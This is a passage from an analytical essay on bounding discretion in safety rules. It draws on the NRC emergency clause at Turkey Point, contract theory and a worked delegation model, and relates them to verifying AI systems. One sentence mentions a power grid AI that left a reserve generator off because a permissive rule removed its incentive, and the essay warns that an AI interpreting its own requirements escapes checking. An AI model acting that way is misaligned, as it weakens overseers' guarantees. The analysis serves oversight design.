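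The clause is meant for cases where there is no time to amend the licence. The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* describes a separate process for unanticipated, temporary breaches, in which the regulator's staff decide whether to enforce the requirement.

### Turkey Point in Hurricane Andrew

On 24 August 1992, Hurricane Andrew passed directly over the Turkey Point plant in Florida with sustained winds of 145 mph. INPO and NRC's *Effect of Hurricane Andrew on the Turkey Point Nuclear Generating Station* (1993), a joint review by an industry institute and the regulator, describes several uses of the clause. Before the storm, the plant's owner, Florida Power and Light, suspended some security duties and fire watches so that staff could shelter in the strongest buildings.

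A later departure concerned cooling. The crew had already shut down both reactors, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown. The storm cut off outside power for more than five days. The technical specifications required the crew to bring the reactors to cold shutdown if the plant couldn't restore a connection within 24 hours. However, the backup cooling pumps ran on steam, which a cold reactor can't supply. The crew therefore kept the reactors in hot shutdown, with electric pumps powered by diesel generators and the steam-driven pumps in reserve. When outside power failed, the electric pumps had stopped for one minute at one reactor and three at the other.

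The crew also postponed part of a test of the system that protects the reactors from excess pressure. They would have needed portable lights inside the containment building, and thought this would make a mistake more likely. A mistake could have caused the cooling system to lose pressure. They completed the tests about two weeks later, when normal lighting was available.

The crew might have been able to meet all the cooling requirements by bringing the reactors to cold shutdown and relying on the electric pumps, but this would have given up a layer of protection. The exception allowed them to consider the purpose of the rule as well as its wording.

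Florida Power and Light's managers concluded that the clause had given them the flexibility they needed. This is favourable evidence, but it is the company's own judgement, and one of its managers sat on the review team. The diesel generators kept working, so the outcome doesn't show whether following the rule would have caused harm. Some of the departures were also foreseeable. The company began preparing almost four days before the storm, and any severe hurricane would raise the question of whether guards should stay outside, so the licence could have included a rule for that.

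### What the clause leaves open

The clause fixes much of how a decision is made, but very little of what the crew may decide:

| Part of the decision | Fixed beforehand | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An emergency with no adequate lawful action immediately apparent | Whether the available protection is adequate |
| Purpose | Protecting public health and safety | How to weigh one danger to the public against another |
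| Approver | At least a senior operator, before the action | Which senior staff are available to take over |
| Reporting | Immediate notice to the NRC of listed events | Whether the NRC will later agree with the decision |
| Action | It must be reasonable | Which actions are permitted |

The clause does not list the actions it permits, so nobody can check in advance that each one preserves a core specification, as a verified permitted list requires. A verifier could confirm that a senior operator had approved a departure, but not that the departure was safe. For that, the clause depends on training, a stated purpose and the prospect of review. Designers of an AI system could borrow its trigger and approval requirements, but they would still need a permitted list to prove what happens after the decision.

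### Specifications as incomplete contracts

The word "reasonable" can be useful in a licence because trained crews and regulators share some understanding of it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI's reward function with a contract that doesn't specify the intended behaviour in every situation. Contracts between people are usually incomplete, and perhaps have to be, but, as with the licence, shared understanding and outside institutions support them. For example, a court can decide what an unclear term requires.

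Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI that can reproduce the human reasoning that connects a contract to this structure. Such an AI might recognise that a rule about cold shutdown exists to keep the fuel cool. This could reduce bad decisions caused by gaps in a specification. But if the AI interpreted its own requirements during operation, the verifier would have to examine those interpretations too. Unchecked interpretations would weaken the guarantee just as the foreman's unchecked order does.

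### Ruling options out without choosing one

Parties who can't foresee every situation can still agree on what they will never do. Hart and Moore's *Agreeing Now to Agree Later* (2004) studies contracts that "rule out but do not rule in". Such a contract is a list of outcomes. The parties commit in advance not to consider anything outside the list, and later bargain freely over what is on it.

A long list gives the parties more flexibility but may weaken their incentive to invest beforehand. If that incentive matters enough, they may prefer a short list, even though it will sometimes exclude the best outcome.

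To illustrate this with invented figures, suppose the mine's owner expects one conflict a year, which better ventilation would prevent for £30,000 a year. If the foreman may run the pump in methane, a conflict usually costs the owner nothing, while the miners bear the risk of an explosion. The owner therefore has little financial reason to buy the ventilation. If the list requires the pump to stay off, each conflict causes a flood that costs the owner £100,000, so the ventilation pays for itself. But the short list also forbids pumping when miners are trapped by rising water, which might be the only time the risk is worth taking.

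The longer list creates the same incentive that led the power grid AI to leave its reserve generator off. In that case, engineers could limit the probability of a conflict directly. A shorter list may be more useful when they can't observe or control what the other party does to prevent conflicts.

The comparison with contracts is limited because the parties to a contract can bargain over the listed outcomes, whereas the foreman may decide alone. The miners would need a representative when the list is written, since they may have no say during the emergency.

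### The delegation problem

A related question is how much freedom to give someone who knows more about the situation but has slightly different aims. Economists call this the delegation problem. In Bengt Holmström's classic formulation, one person sets the limits and a better-informed person chooses within them. The first can't use payments or penalties to change what the second wants.

In the standard example, a number s describes the situation and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best action a equals s. Only the decision-maker can see s, and they prefer the action s + b, where b is their bias, here 0.1. The loss from an action is the squared error, (a − s)². For the mine, a could represent how hard to run the pump, and the decision-maker could be a foreman who always wants to pump a little too hard.

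If the designers fix the action in advance, they can't use what the foreman knows. Their best choice is 0.5, which gives an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. With full discretion, he always chooses s + 0.1, so the loss is always 0.010. Full discretion is better here because ignoring his knowledge adds much more loss than his bias does.

A cap of 0.9 does better still. When s is below 0.8, the foreman chooses s + 0.1 as before. When s is higher, the cap holds him to 0.9. The average loss is

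0.8 × 0.01 + ∫ (0.9 − s)² ds, with s from 0.8 to 1,

which is about 0.0087. The cap helps because it pulls the action down when the foreman would otherwise go too high. If s is 0.9, for example, he would choose 1.0 with full discretion, but the cap makes him choose exactly the right action. Even when s is 1, the capped action is only 0.1 too low, so the error is no larger than before. A minimum action would make matters worse, because it would push the foreman further in the direction of his bias.

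A larger bias changes the ranking:

| Rule | Loss if b = 0.1 | Loss if b = 0.3 | Loss if b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed action of 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Full discretion | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.360 |
| Cap of 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.063 | 0.180 |
| Best cap for that bias | 0.0087 (cap 0.9) | 0.054 (cap 0.7) | 0.083 (cap 0.5) |

Full discretion is worse than a fixed action once the bias, b, exceeds about 0.29. When b is below 0.5, the best cap is 1 − b, which still leaves the foreman some freedom. At 0.5 or above, the designers should fix the action themselves.

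The right cap depends on the bias. With a bias of 0.1, a cap of 0.8 gives the same average loss as no cap, and a lower cap is worse. A cap of 1.1 or more would never restrict the foreman. If he preferred to pump too little, even the cap of 0.9 would have no effect. Designers who don't know which way people will err therefore can't rely on this result to choose a list.

### Average loss and rare disasters

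These figures are averages, so they don't establish a worst-case safety bound. A rule that always loses 0.01 has a higher average loss than one that loses nothing 99% of the time and 0.9 otherwise, which averages 0.009. But the second rule may be unacceptable if a loss of 0.9 represents an explosion. In the original example, the cap of 0.9 reduces the average loss but not the largest loss, which is still 0.01.

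The calculation also assumes that s never exceeds 1. Suppose an unforeseen emergency makes 1.5 the best action. With full discretion, the foreman chooses 1.6 and the loss is still 0.01, but the cap limits him to 0.9 and the loss rises to 0.36. If this happened more than about four times in 1,000, full discretion would have the lower average loss. In the Three Mile Island emergency, the right action similarly lay outside the limits that the licensing process had set.

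It would be safer to use averages only to choose among lists in which every option preserves the core specification. For instance, the designers would exclude the options that could cause an explosion before deciding how much freedom to allow among the rest. This still wouldn't protect against situations missing from the world model.

### The case for tight rules

Tight rules have advantages that the delegation example leaves out. They make behaviour predictable, which matters when people have to coordinate, as two crews do under the aviation precedence rule. A crew that departed from the rule to make a wiser choice might still cause a collision if the other crew expected it to follow the rule.

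Fixed rules also make it easier to hold people responsible. An investigator can compare an action with a fixed rule, but a dispute over whether the action was reasonable may depend on hindsight. Discretion lets an organisation leave a difficult conflict unresolved and blame whoever has to settle it. If the mine's owner must decide in advance between the risks of flood and explosion, the owner is responsible for that choice.

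Finally, a tight rule can protect the decision-maker from pressure. A foreman may know the right decision but also know that a flooded mine will cost his employer a fortune. If that pressure raises his bias from 0.1 to 0.3, the average loss under full discretion increases ninefold, while the loss from a fixed action doesn't change. The NRC's draft clarification makes this concern more serious because senior managers who take over a decision may have stronger commercial motives than the operator they replace.

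These are good reasons to settle a conflict in advance when designers understand it well. They are weaker when designers did not foresee the situation, since a predictable rule can still require the wrong action. The NRC had strict rules before 1983 and decided they needed an exception. For Turkey Point, it might have been best to decide in advance when guards should shelter from a hurricane, but leave the crew some freedom over how to keep the reactors cool.
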